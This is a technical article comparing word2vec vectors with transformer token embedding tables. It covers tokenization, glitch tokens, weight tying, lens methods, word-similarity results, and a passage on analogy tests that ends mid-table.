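fastText sums the vectors of a word's pieces into one fixed vector, so the user never gets the pieces separately. In a transformer, each piece enters the first layer as a token with its own row, and the layers have to combine the pieces into a word. Many rows therefore stand for fragments. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) report in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* that 28,000 of the 50,688 rows in the vocabulary shared by the open models Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B are full words or beginnings of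 words. The others continue a word that another token began. The row for "et" is used in "Jet" and every other word that the tokenizer (the program that splits the text) splits that way, so it cannot hold the meaning of any one of them.

The clearest loss in moving from a word2vec table to a token embedding layer is that most names no longer have their own row. word2vec's phrase vocabulary had single entries for people such as Steve Ballmer, but GPT-2's BPE tokenizer and BERT's WordPiece tokenizer never join two words, and they usually split a rare surname into smaller pieces.

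### How large the tables are

Both tables have one row per vocabulary entry, so a smaller vocabulary means fewer rows. The word2vec vectors Google published, trained on about 100 billion words of news, cover 3 million words and phrases. BERT-base's token embedding table has about a hundredth as many rows.

| Table | Rows | Numbers per row | Total | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 3,000,000 | 300 | 900 million | no layers above it |
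| BERT-base | 30,522 | 768 | 23.4 million | 21% of 110 million |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 38.6 million | 31% of 124 million |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | about 2% of 7 billion |

The Google News word2vec table has 38 times as many numbers as BERT-base's embedding table. Nearly everything word2vec learns is in its vectors, while almost 80 percent of BERT-base's parameters are outside the table, mostly in the transformer layers. The table's share is even smaller in large models because the layers grow faster than the table. The table in Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, has fewer rows than GPT-2's, but they are much longer.

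Vocabularies have since grown again. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from 2026, has 248,320 entries, and Google's Gemma 4 has 262,144 (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *GlitchPatch*). If its rows were as long as Mistral's, Qwen's table would hold about a billion numbers, more than the Google News file but under 4 percent of the model's 27 billion parameters.

### Training without a window

Skip-gram updates a word's vector directly, using one neighbour and a few noise words at a time. Mikolov and colleagues chose a random window size for each word, from one to ten words on each side, so that closer neighbours were used more often.

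A transformer's input table has no window or training objective of its own. After the model predicts a token, backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving down through every layer to the input table. In GPT-2, the row for "cat" can receive a correction from every later prediction in the passage, up to about a thousand tokens away, and in BERT from any hidden token on either side. The size and direction of the correction depend on the attention weights, the matrices in all the layers and the other words in the passage.

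The transformer's training objective does not train a row to predict its neighbours or score one row against another, so Levy and Goldberg's formula, which relates word2vec's dot products to PMI, does not apply to the input table. Training adjusts each row to help the layers above it, which are changing at the same time. The resulting rows suit only their own model, while word2vec's vectors were meant for use in other programs.

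When the embedding table is used for input, a row is updated only if its token appears in the current training batch. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked the table across 339 training checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. The vectors for the most frequent words settled into their final arrangement early and lost all trace of their random starting values, while those for rare words kept part of their initial arrangement. word2vec avoids the worst of this problem by dropping the rarest words. A transformer usually takes its vocabulary from a tokenizer trained earlier, often on different text, and keeps every entry.

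### Tokens that training hardly touched

The best-known result of this mismatch is " SolidGoldMagikarp", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary that triggers strange behaviour in some models that use that vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins listed 141 such entries, now called glitch tokens, in 2023. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of them never occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data with 9 billion tokens.

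Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, detect undertrained tokens from the model's weights. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every number slightly at each step. Corrections from the data offset this for ordinary tokens, but the row of a token that never appears shrinks toward zero. If each step removes one part in 100,000, less than 1 percent of the row's original length is left after 500,000 steps. Very short rows therefore suggest undertrained tokens. This test fails for models such as GPT-2 that also use the embedding matrix as their output table, because every prediction then corrects every row. For those models, Land and Bartolo averaged the output rows of tokens known to be unused and looked for other rows that point in nearly the same direction.

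They then tested the 2 percent most suspicious tokens in each model with prompts designed to make the model repeat a token. A token counted as undertrained if the model gave it less than a 1 percent probability in every prompt. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the weight-based scores closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. Testing all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo found 191 undertrained ones, 175 of which were in the 2 percent shortlist.

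Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. The number seems to depend mainly on vocabulary size and on how much the tokenizer's training text differs from the model's. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same text, had 10 confirmed cases. OLMo, which uses nearly the same tokenizer but different training data, had about 175. BPE also contributes because it keeps the intermediate tokens from its merges. GPT-2 has an entry for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", which the tokenizer hardly ever produces because the longer entry replaces it. A single document can be enough to create an entry. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German entries in StarCoder2, a model for programming code, to one file of solutions to a word game.

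In 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten open-weight models and found much higher rates. Between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of entries failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. Spelling and counting are hard even with well-trained tokens, because a token's row need not record its letters. But Qwen3.8-27B failed even to repeat 6.8 percent of its entries. These figures do not show that the problem has grown, because Land and Bartolo left out tokens that are only part of a character, tested only a shortlist and set a stricter threshold for failure.

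The 2026 work also shows that the fault usually lies in the token, not the text it stands for. Given the single token "fortawesome", the name of a set of icons, one model described a game about building forts. When a space was added after "fort", the text split into ordinary tokens and the model described the icons. Tang and colleagues then replaced each faulty token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text, choosing the best of up to eight candidates and leaving the model unchanged. On average this repaired 85 percent of the faulty tokens. Deleting the merge rules that create the faulty tokens worked much less well. In Qwen3.8-27B it repaired 41 percent of them but broke 6.5 percent of the normal ones, because tokens such as "Infrastructure" are built from the faulty "rastructure".

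## What became of word2vec's second table, the output vectors?

By default, word2vec saves only its input table, which holds the vectors it predicts from. It discards its output table, which holds the vectors it scores as possible answers (skip-gram's context vectors). A transformer needs both tables to run, because it takes tokens as input and also scores them as possible outputs.

Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016), in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, used the usually discarded output vectors to rank web pages. They trained CBOW on 619 million Bing search queries and kept both tables. The input vectors closest to that of "yale" belonged to "harvard", "nyu" and "cornell", and the closest output vectors belonged to "faculty", "alumni" and "orientation". Two input vectors are similar when their words have similar neighbours, while an input vector and an output vector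 are similar when their words occur together. Comparing a query's input vectors with a page's output vectors therefore helps to distinguish a page about Albuquerque, with words like "population" and "metropolitan", from a page that mentions the city once. The method improved the order of pages that a search engine had already selected, but it returned loosely related pages when used alone to search a larger set.

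Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, suggested a reason for having two tables. The word "dog" rarely appears near another "dog", so the model should give that pair a low score. With a single table the score would be v·v, the squared length of the vector, which can never be negative.

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, tried a single table anyway. On SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, skip-gram's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.30 to 0.17. The output vectors from the two-table model, which users normally throw away, scored 0.29. *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (2019) gets around the problem by flipping the sign of half the coordinates when a word serves as a neighbour. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then has the context vector (0.6, −0.8), and the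 dot product of the two is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. This halved the number of parameters and gave vectors of comparable quality.

### Scoring tokens with a hidden state

A transformer scores a token by h·u, the dot product of its last hidden state h and the token's output row u. Skip-gram uses v·u, where v is the input word's vector and is the same in every sentence. Suppose the output row for "flooded" is (2, 0) and the row for "lent" is (0, 2). If skip-gram's vector for "bank" is (1, 1), both words always score 2 as neighbours of "bank". A transformer might compute the hidden state (1.5, 0.2) after "the river rose and the bank", which gives "flooded" a score of 3.0 and "lent" a score of 0.4. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the softmax would give "flooded" a probability of 93 percent. After a sentence about money, the hidden state might be (0.2, 1.5), and the scores would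 swap.

The training step also resembles skip-gram's. If the next word is "flooded", its row moves toward h in proportion to the error, here 0.07, and the row for "lent" moves away by the same proportion. Tokens that fit the same contexts therefore end up with similar output rows. At the optimum, h·u equals the logarithm of the token's probability in that context, plus a constant that is the same for every token. A transformer's output table is therefore trained much more like a word2vec table than its input table is.

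### One table for both jobs

Both tables have one row per token, so a model whose rows and hidden states have the same length can use one matrix for both. Press and Wolf proposed this, now known as weight tying, at about the same time as *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* (Inan, Khosravi and Socher, 2016). Both groups worked with LSTM language models, in which the tables made up much of the network. Press and Wolf's large model had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and rows of 1,500 numbers, so tying cut the model from 66 million parameters to 51 million. Its perplexity fell from 78.4 to 74.3 on the test text but rose from 37.8 to 48.5 on the training text, so the tied model memorized less.

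Inan and colleagues arrived at tying from a complaint about how language models learn. Standard training treats all wrong answers alike, so a model that expects "july" when the text has "august" gets no credit for being close. They added a second objective with a softer target, which spreads some probability over words whose input vectors resemble that of the right word. Under simplifying assumptions, this objective reaches its minimum when, for every training example,

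W h = L u

Here W is the output table, L is the input table, h is the hidden state and u is the input vector of the right word. The left side lists the model's scores for all words, and the right side lists how similar each word is to the right one. If this holds for enough different contexts, W must equal L A for some square matrix A. The scores are then L (A h), and since the layers below can learn to produce A h, the model can use L as its output table. In practice, most of the improvement came from tying, which lowered the large network's perplexity from 72.6 to 69.0. Adding the extra objective lowered it only to 68.5.

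Goldberg and Levy's objection doesn't apply to these models because the layers between input and output change the vector v into h, so the score for a second "dog" is h·v rather than v·v.

Tying also helped because the untied input table was poor. When Press and Wolf trained a small LSTM on Wikipedia text, its input vectors had a correlation of 0.26 with human ratings on MEN, another list of word pairs. Its output vectors and a tied model's vectors both reached 0.50. Each prediction updates every output row but only the input rows of the context words, so Press and Wolf reasoned that a tied table should behave mostly like an output table. In their large network, word similarities in the tied table had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those in an untied output table and 0.45 with those in an untied input table.

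GPT-2 and BERT both use weight tying, with one table for both input and output vectors (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*). A separate output table would have made the smallest GPT-2 nearly a third larger.

### What tying assumes about language

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, distinguish two ways words can be alike. Two words are semantically equivalent if swapping them never changes the predictions for the words around them. For example, a model should fill the gap in "the [ ] of water is half empty" with "glass" or "cup", and changing "empty" to "full" should not affect that prediction. Two words are conditionally equivalent if they are equally likely to fill every gap, as "empty" and "full" are in "the glass of water is half [ ]". Bertolotti and Cazzola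 define the distributional hypothesis as the claim that these two kinds of equivalence always coincide.

Semantic equivalence matters for the input table and conditional equivalence for the output table. If two tokens are conditionally equivalent, meaning equally likely in every context, their rows in the output table have the same dot product with every hidden state, so the difference between the rows is at right angles to every hidden state. When the hidden states span all the dimensions, that difference must be zero and the rows are identical. For the input table, the proof only limits how far apart the rows of semantically equivalent tokens can be, and it covers only a simplified network with one attention layer.

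If the hypothesis holds, both tables should group the same words, and one matrix can replace them. Where it fails, training pulls a shared row in two different directions. For example, "begin" and "commence" mean nearly the same thing to a reader, but a model should write "begin" far more often.

Bertolotti and Cazzola tested this with a tiny transformer that filled gaps in strings of binary digits. The last symbol in each string showed whether the digits' sum was even or odd. Each digit had two interchangeable symbols. The two symbols for 1 were equally common, but one symbol for 0 was nine times as common as the other. With separate tables, the vectors for the two 0 symbols moved closer together in the input table and stayed apart in the output table. With a tied table, the distance between them was unstable, and the model was slightly less accurate.

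Some models add a learned constant to each token's score, and in the toy case this constant could produce the fixed nine-to-one ratio even if the rows were identical. Bertolotti and Cazzola assume an output layer without these constants, though they mention that a looser definition of the hypothesis would allow consistent differences in probability. They also concede that it may be impossible to measure how far the hypothesis holds for a real data set.

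### Different shapes for the two tables

Natural language probably satisfies the hypothesis only roughly, and Bertolotti and Cazzola suggest that tying may therefore help early in training and hurt later. They offer this to explain the results of *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020), which trained variants of multilingual BERT. That model covers 104 languages with about 120,000 tokens, and its shared table holds 92 million of its 178 million parameters. As in word2vec, the output table is no longer needed after pre-training, when BERT is fine-tuned for a task. Tying therefore doesn't make the fine-tuned model any smaller, but it forces the input rows to be as long as the output rows.

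Separating the tables without changing their size made little difference. The average score on a set of multilingual tasks rose from 62.3 to 62.7, and scores on some tasks fell slightly. Chung and colleagues got a larger gain by making the input table smaller and the model deeper. Cutting the input rows from 768 numbers to 128 removed 77 million parameters from the fine-tuned model and lowered the score to 60.2. Using the saved parameters for 11 more transformer layers raised it to 66.2. The deeper model is about the same size as the original but needs more computation for each text, because a layer does far more arithmetic than a table lookup.

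Lengthening the output rows from 768 to 3,072 numbers also raised the score of the model with short input rows, from 60.2 to 61.8, although fine-tuning used none of the added parameters. Chung and colleagues attribute this gain to the last layers, which specialized less in the pretraining task when the output table was larger. Their results are stronger evidence against equal row lengths in models with huge vocabularies than against sharing itself.

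### Reading hidden states through the output table

Every layer of a transformer adds to the same running vector, so the output table can also score a hidden state from the middle of the network. The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, normalizes the hidden state after, say, layer 10 and multiplies it by the output table. The result is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. These predictions approach the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

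The logit lens assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often false. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, first passes the hidden state h through a learned matrix A and a learned shift b for that layer:

scores = output table × normalize(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The remaining gap, measured in bits, is 0 when the two predictions are identical.

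Goldberg and Levy's problem reappears when the logit lens is applied to a tied model. Before the first layer, the vector for "dog" is essentially its own row in the output table, so "dog" tends to score highly as the next token. The layers have to move the vector away from that row to predict a different word.

### What tying does inside a transformer

Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied transformers to find out which role, input or output, shapes a shared table. Their main pair was two versions of OLMo-1B, a tied one from February 2024 and an untied one from July 2024. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the raw cosine similarity between their rows for the same token is close to 0. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from one table to the other before averaging the cosine similarity over all tokens. They did the same for GPT-Neo-2.7B, which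 is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which is not.

| Tables compared | OLMo-1B | GPT-Neo and Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Untied output table and tied table | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Untied input table and tied table | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Untied input table and untied output table | 0.574 | 0.518 |

In both pairs the tied table looks more like an output table than an input table, as Press and Wolf found for LSTMs. A linear map can make even unrelated tables look somewhat alike, so the differences between rows mean more than the values. Comparing nearest neighbours, which needs no map, gave the same result. In OLMo, tokens in the tied table shared 73 percent of their ten nearest neighbours with the untied output table and 50 percent with the untied input table. For GPT-Neo and Pythia the difference was much smaller, 41 percent against 37.

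Measured with the tuned lens, the gap between the input layer and the final prediction was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 bits in the untied one. It narrowed in later layers. Lopardo and colleagues interpret this as a drawback of tying, since the first layers have to work with vectors that suit prediction better than reading. They acknowledge that later layers may make up for it.

They explain this by the stronger corrections that the shared table receives from its output role. In the untied OLMo, the output table changed much faster than the input table. After 20,000 training steps, the output rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input rows. Lopardo and colleagues then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the corrections from each role separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70 percent of the total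 size of the corrections came from the output side.

To test whether this imbalance was the cause, they multiplied the corrections from the input side by five and trained for 10,000 steps. The tied table's similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but tiny. If the 70 to 30 split had otherwise stayed the same, the input side would have supplied about two thirds of the total, yet the tied table was still much more similar to the output table. The size of the corrections is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Perplexity got slightly worse, from 35.7 to 36.6, and other test scores showed no consistent change.

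The two OLMo models also learned from different versions of the training data, so some of the difference between their tables, and some of the 2.2-bit gap, may come from the text. Among the other pairs, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B differ in size, and GPT-Neo and Pythia learned from the same collection of text but are separate model families. Each setting also had only one training run. Press and Wolf's LSTM comparison used the same text for the tied and untied models, which makes the resemblance to the output table more convincing than the claim that tying harms the early layers.

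### Which models tie their tables

By May 2026, small open-weight models usually tied their input and output tables and large ones usually didn't. The Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters tie them, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and all sizes of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 also have separate tables. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) lists Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and Gemma 3 among the tied models. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, so it is an exception to the pattern.

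The number of parameters that tying saves explains most of this. In Pythia-70M, the two tables hold 73 percent of the parameters, and tying them would shrink the model from 70 million to 45 million parameters. In Pythia-2.8B, tying would save less than 5 percent.

Untied models, which keep separate input and output tables, give each token two vectors, as word2vec did. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found that these two vectors are largely at right angles, and that nearly all models with crowded input vectors are tied, meaning they use one table for both input and output.

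## Does the embedding table of a large model still place similar words together?

Press and Wolf judged their LSTM tables by a standard test for static vectors, which compares the similarity of two words' vectors with the rating people gave the pair. The test also works on the input table of a large transformer, as long as each test word has its own row.

### Word pairs rated by people

Suppose people rate "car" as most similar to "truck", then "road", "wallet" and "opinion". A program ranks the same pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors. If its ranking differs only in putting "wallet" ahead of "road", Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.8. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so vectors whose similarities all lie between 0.02 and 0.2 can still get a perfect score.

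WordSim-353, from 2001, has 353 word pairs, each rated by 13 to 16 people. Its ratings mix similarity, as between cars and trucks, with relatedness, as between cars and roads. Researchers later split the list into one part for each. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a list of 999 pairs, to measure similarity alone. About 50 people rated each pair. According to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017), the raters agreed with one another at a correlation of 0.67, which is a rough ceiling for a model. Hill and colleagues noted that automatic methods had already reached the level of agreement between raters on older lists but fell well short of it on *SimLex-999*. Press and Wolf's skip-gram vectors, for example, score 0.30.

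### Pythia and OLMo during training

Papadimitriou and Prince ran this kind of test on their 339 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B, which let them see when the structure appears. Their method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. It lists the distance in the embedding table between every pair of words in a set, makes a second list of distances from another source, and correlates the two. The second list can come from human ratings, for example, in which case it covers only the rated pairs. It can also come from grammar, with a distance of 0 between two words that are the same part of speech and 1 otherwise.

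They correlated the lists with Kendall's τ, which takes every two word pairs and checks whether both sources put them in the same order. In the "car" example, five of the six checks agree and one disagrees, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's measure gave 0.8 for the same rankings, and τ values tend to look lower than Spearman's.

Pythia's match with SimLex was close to its final level within 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The match with human ratings and with grammatical classes peaked by about 15 percent of training, and the match with grammatical classes then fell somewhat and levelled off. The exception was OLMo's match with parts of speech, which kept rising. The output tables of both models behaved much like the input tables.

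At the end of training, Pythia's input table correlated with the two parts of WordSim as follows, with GloVe for comparison:

| Vectors | Similarity ("car", "truck") | Relatedness ("car", "road") |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B input table | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| GloVe | 0.59 | 0.50 |

GloVe and Pythia are practically equal on similarity, since each part of WordSim has fewer than 353 pairs and a gap of 0.03 means little. Pythia is far behind on relatedness, possibly because GloVe's published vectors add a word's vectors from both of its tables. Mitra and colleagues had found that an input vector and an output vector are close when their words occur together, so the sum probably brings in relatedness. A transformer can leave that relation out of its input table, because attention can connect "car" with "road" whenever both are in the text. Papadimitriou and Prince did not test either explanation.

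The rows kept moving after the match with human ratings had levelled off. In the largest late changes, rare technical nouns moved closer to their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" or "qubit" and "qubits". Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that this is a side effect of learning what the words mean, since a singular and its plural mean nearly the same thing. The pairs that moved apart mostly consisted of a common word and a word fragment, such as "of" and "teasp". Words of similar frequency rank also moved steadily closer together throughout training.

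Papadimitriou and Prince found that even among the 1,000 most frequent words, only the embeddings of the top 100 had lost all trace of their random starting values. A word ranked 500th is still very common, so the embeddings of the tens of thousands of rarer words probably keep at least as much of their starting values. Rarer words' embeddings moved further per occurrence, but those words occurred too seldom to compensate.

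### The nearest neighbours of "run"

Searching for the nearest rows gives much weaker evidence that the table places similar words together. Shravan, who proposes computing input vectors from a token's spelling instead of learning them, searched the input tables of six open-weight models, ranging from SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. Shravan first subtracted the average row from every row, because all rows share a component that inflates their similarities, and then found the five rows closest to each of 20 probe words.

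The five rows closest to "run" in DeepSeek-V3's embedding table were all the same word in another written form, such as " run" with a space in front, "Run" and ".run". None was "running", "runner" or "ran", although DeepSeek-V3 had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B gave the same kind of list.

These duplicates arise because most tokenizers treat the space before a word as part of the token, so "run" in the middle of a sentence and "run" after an opening bracket have separate rows in the table. The two rows start with different random values, but both tokens appear among much the same words, so training moves the rows closer together, as the distributional hypothesis predicts. word2vec splits text at spaces, so it doesn't have a separate entry for a word with a space in front.

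The share of spelling variants among the five nearest rows differed between models:

| Model | Vocabulary | Spelling variants among the five nearest rows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,144 | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,256 | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 151,936 | 46% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 49,152 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | 35% |

A table of random numbers gave almost no spelling variants. Each percentage is based on only 100 neighbours, so small differences between models mean little. Neither model size nor amount of training explains the order. The averages also understate the effect, because some probe words, such as "magnetized", have no row of their own. Shravan averaged the rows of their pieces, and the result for "magnetized" lies close to the row for "magnet", which counts as a different word. In the two word families least affected by this, about two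 thirds of the neighbours were spelling variants.

### Why a good correlation and a poor neighbour list can go together

Suppose the row for "run" has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with " run", 0.55 with "Run", 0.45 with ".run", 0.30 with "running", 0.15 with "walk" and 0.01 with "carpet". People would also rank "running", "walk" and "carpet" in that order, so the rank correlation with human ratings is perfect for those three words. But the three nearest rows are all variants of "run" itself.

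WordSim and SimLex contain no pairs of a word and its own capitalized form, so Papadimitriou and Prince measured distances only between distinct whole words. Shravan searched the whole vocabulary, where a common word has several spelling variants, and listed only the five nearest rows. If "running" were the sixth-nearest row to "run" among DeepSeek-V3's 129,280, it would be missing from the list despite being closer to "run" than almost every other token.

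A longer list from a smaller model fits this explanation. Shravan trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 on 2.5 billion tokens and looked at the ten rows nearest to "nation". Two were spelling variants, and the rest included "world", "population", "regime" and "establishment", along with fragments such as "itution". Related words seem to come next after the spelling variants.

Guha found the same ordering in the input tables of dozens of open models. Most pairs of rows were nearly at right angles, and the few clearly similar pairs were mainly variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". "Cat" and "dog" were only weakly similar. In an explanation Guha calls speculative, related words each lean toward a shared direction, such as one for "animal", rather than directly toward each other. If "cat" and "dog" each have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with that direction and nothing else in common,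 their similarity to each other is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. That is small, but in most models with well-spread rows, a similarity above roughly 0.09 puts a pair in the top few percent.

### Groups of words in RoBERTa's table

If related words share directions, they should form groups even where no two of them are very close. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, looked for these groups in the input table of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with BERT's design and more training. They wanted to test whether a transformer could work without stored word meanings, using each row as a placeholder and deriving the meaning from context.

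They sorted the 50,265 rows into 200 clusters with k-means, which places 200 centres among the rows, assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They then read through the clusters, set aside 74 that consisted of word fragments and symbols or were too small to be interesting, and listed 67 as clear examples of grouping by meaning. These included clusters of body parts, words for smells, North American sports teams, and words of disgust and ridicule such as "horrible" and "bizarre".

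Spelling also shaped the clusters. Two of them hold colours and flavours, one with capitals ("Blue", "Chocolate") and one without ("orange", "chocolate"). First names are also split into two clusters, by whether the token begins with a space. Other clusters contain words that end in "-ing" or "-ed", regardless of meaning.

People who label clusters by eye can see the meanings they hope to find, so Grindrod and Grindrod added a statistical test. They took published ratings of how pleasant, concrete or taboo a word is, how much it sounds like what it means, and at what age people learn it. For each cluster, they compared the spread of ratings with those of 100,000 random sets of the same size. The cluster with "horrible" contains 340 words rated for pleasantness, and 79 percent of them score below 4 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 18 percent of all the rated words in the table.

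Of the 200 clusters, 73 had an improbable spread on at least one of the five ratings. This was true of concreteness in 60 clusters, age of learning in 36 and pleasantness in 27. The results for taboo words and sound were weak. Only six clusters stood out for taboo words, two of them because they had a single rated word each, and Grindrod and Grindrod doubt that the nine clusters for sound reflect sound. Age of learning is closely tied to word frequency, which might explain its result. The results for concreteness and pleasantness are harder to explain in other ways, and they are enough to rule out the idea that the table's rows serve only as placeholders, at least in RoBERTa.

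### Reading a scale off the table

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured shared directions in newer and larger models. They used a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, who rated words on scales such as kind to cruel or foolish to wise. Each word received about 24 ratings on each scale. After dropping words that the models split into pieces, they had 301 words and 28 scales.

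To find the direction for a scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one row from the other in each pair, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged the results. A word's position on the scale is the cosine similarity between its row and this direction. For example, in two dimensions, if the direction from cruel to kind is (1, 0), a word with the row (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 and counts as fairly kind, while one with the row (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.6.

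In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these positions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The correlations were somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Gemma 3 uses the same table for input and output, so its result may come partly from training on the output side.

The 28 scales also overlapped much as they do in people's answers. Three combined dimensions captured 40 to 55 percent of the variation in the words' positions. They resemble the three dimensions psychologists have found in surveys since the 1950s (good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive). When Kozlowski and colleagues used a transformation to remove these overlaps, the match with human ratings fell by about 20 percent.

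They then tested whether the layers above use this arrangement. They moved the row for a word such as "winter" along one scale by 35 percent of the row's length, then rescaled the row to its original length. They asked the model which of two opposites it associated more with the word. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel". Across words and scales, these side effects were larger when the two scales' directions were more closely aligned. A word's position in the embedding space therefore affects the model's answers, which a correlation with human ratings alone could not show.

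### Single words in the layers above

Some comparisons of static vectors with transformers take a word's vector from a higher layer instead of the input table, so their results can seem to contradict those for the table. Lenci, Sahlgren and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative evaluation and analysis of three generations of Distributional Semantic Models*, averaged BERT's contextual vectors for each word over many occurrences to get one vector per word. Static vectors did better than these averages on most tests of words without context.

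In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models one word at a time and took the last hidden state as the word's vector. If a model split the word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' last hidden states. They then compared how similar the vectors were in random pairs, pairs related by meaning, and pairs related by form, such as a word and its plural.

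Word2vec, GloVe, the sentence model SBERT and Google's PaLM 2 embedding model separated the related pairs from the random ones best. Most of the others did poorly, including the open-weight Llama, Mistral and OLMo models. Apple's open model OpenELM and OpenAI's embedding model ada-002 gave high similarities to all three kinds of pair. According to the paper's abstract, large models group related words more tightly, but the comparison supports this claim for only a few of them.

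In a model that generates text, the last hidden state is an odd choice for representing the meaning of a lone word. Training shapes that vector to match the output row of the next token, so for "car" it should reflect what tends to follow "car" at the start of a text. SBERT, the PaLM 2 model and ada-002 had the advantage of being built to produce vectors for comparison, but ada-002 still separated the pairs poorly, so a model's purpose explains only part of the result.

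## Can analogies still be solved by adding and subtracting vectors?

Similarity tests use only the distance between two vectors. Word2vec became famous because the difference between two vectors also carries meaning, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Early accuracy figures overstated how well this method works, mostly because of a rule in the test. Still, the arithmetic works for some relations, in both static vectors and transformers, and the statistics of text explain why.

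### The test from 2013

Suppose vectors have two coordinates, with Greece at (1, 2), Athens at (3, 2), China at (1, −2) and Beijing at (3, −2). To answer "Greece is to Athens as China is to ?", a program subtracts Greece from Athens, which gives (2, 0), and adds China, which gives (3, −2). It then picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, which is Beijing. The four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this model of analogy in 1973, and it worked well on a small set of animal words.

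Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 such questions. About 8,900 concern meaning, such as capitals, currencies and family members, and the rest concern grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. The researchers listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions, so 68 American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions. Only the exact expected word counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong.

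Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 coordinates, trained on six billion words of news, solved 65.6 percent of the analogies. The best vectors published by other groups solved 12.3 percent, and Mikolov's own earlier vectors, taken from a language model, solved 24.6 percent. Guessing from the million-word vocabulary would have scored almost zero. Some wrong answers were near misses, as when one set of vectors, given that copper goes with "Cu", paired uranium with "plutonium". Averaging the differences from ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 10 points.

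### The words that the search skips

Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test on skip-gram vectors without this rule, the arithmetic almost never gave the right answer. The word nearest the result was the starting word ("China" in the question above) in 93 percent of cases and the example answer ("Athens") in another 5 percent.

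A little algebra explains this. When all vectors have length 1, the method ranks each candidate by its similarity to the example answer, minus its similarity to the example word, plus its similarity to the starting word. Take "cow is to cows as dog is to ?", with invented but plausible similarities:

| Candidate | Similarity to "cows" | Similarity to "cow" | Similarity to "dog" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
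| dog | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| dogs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| cows | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| cow | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

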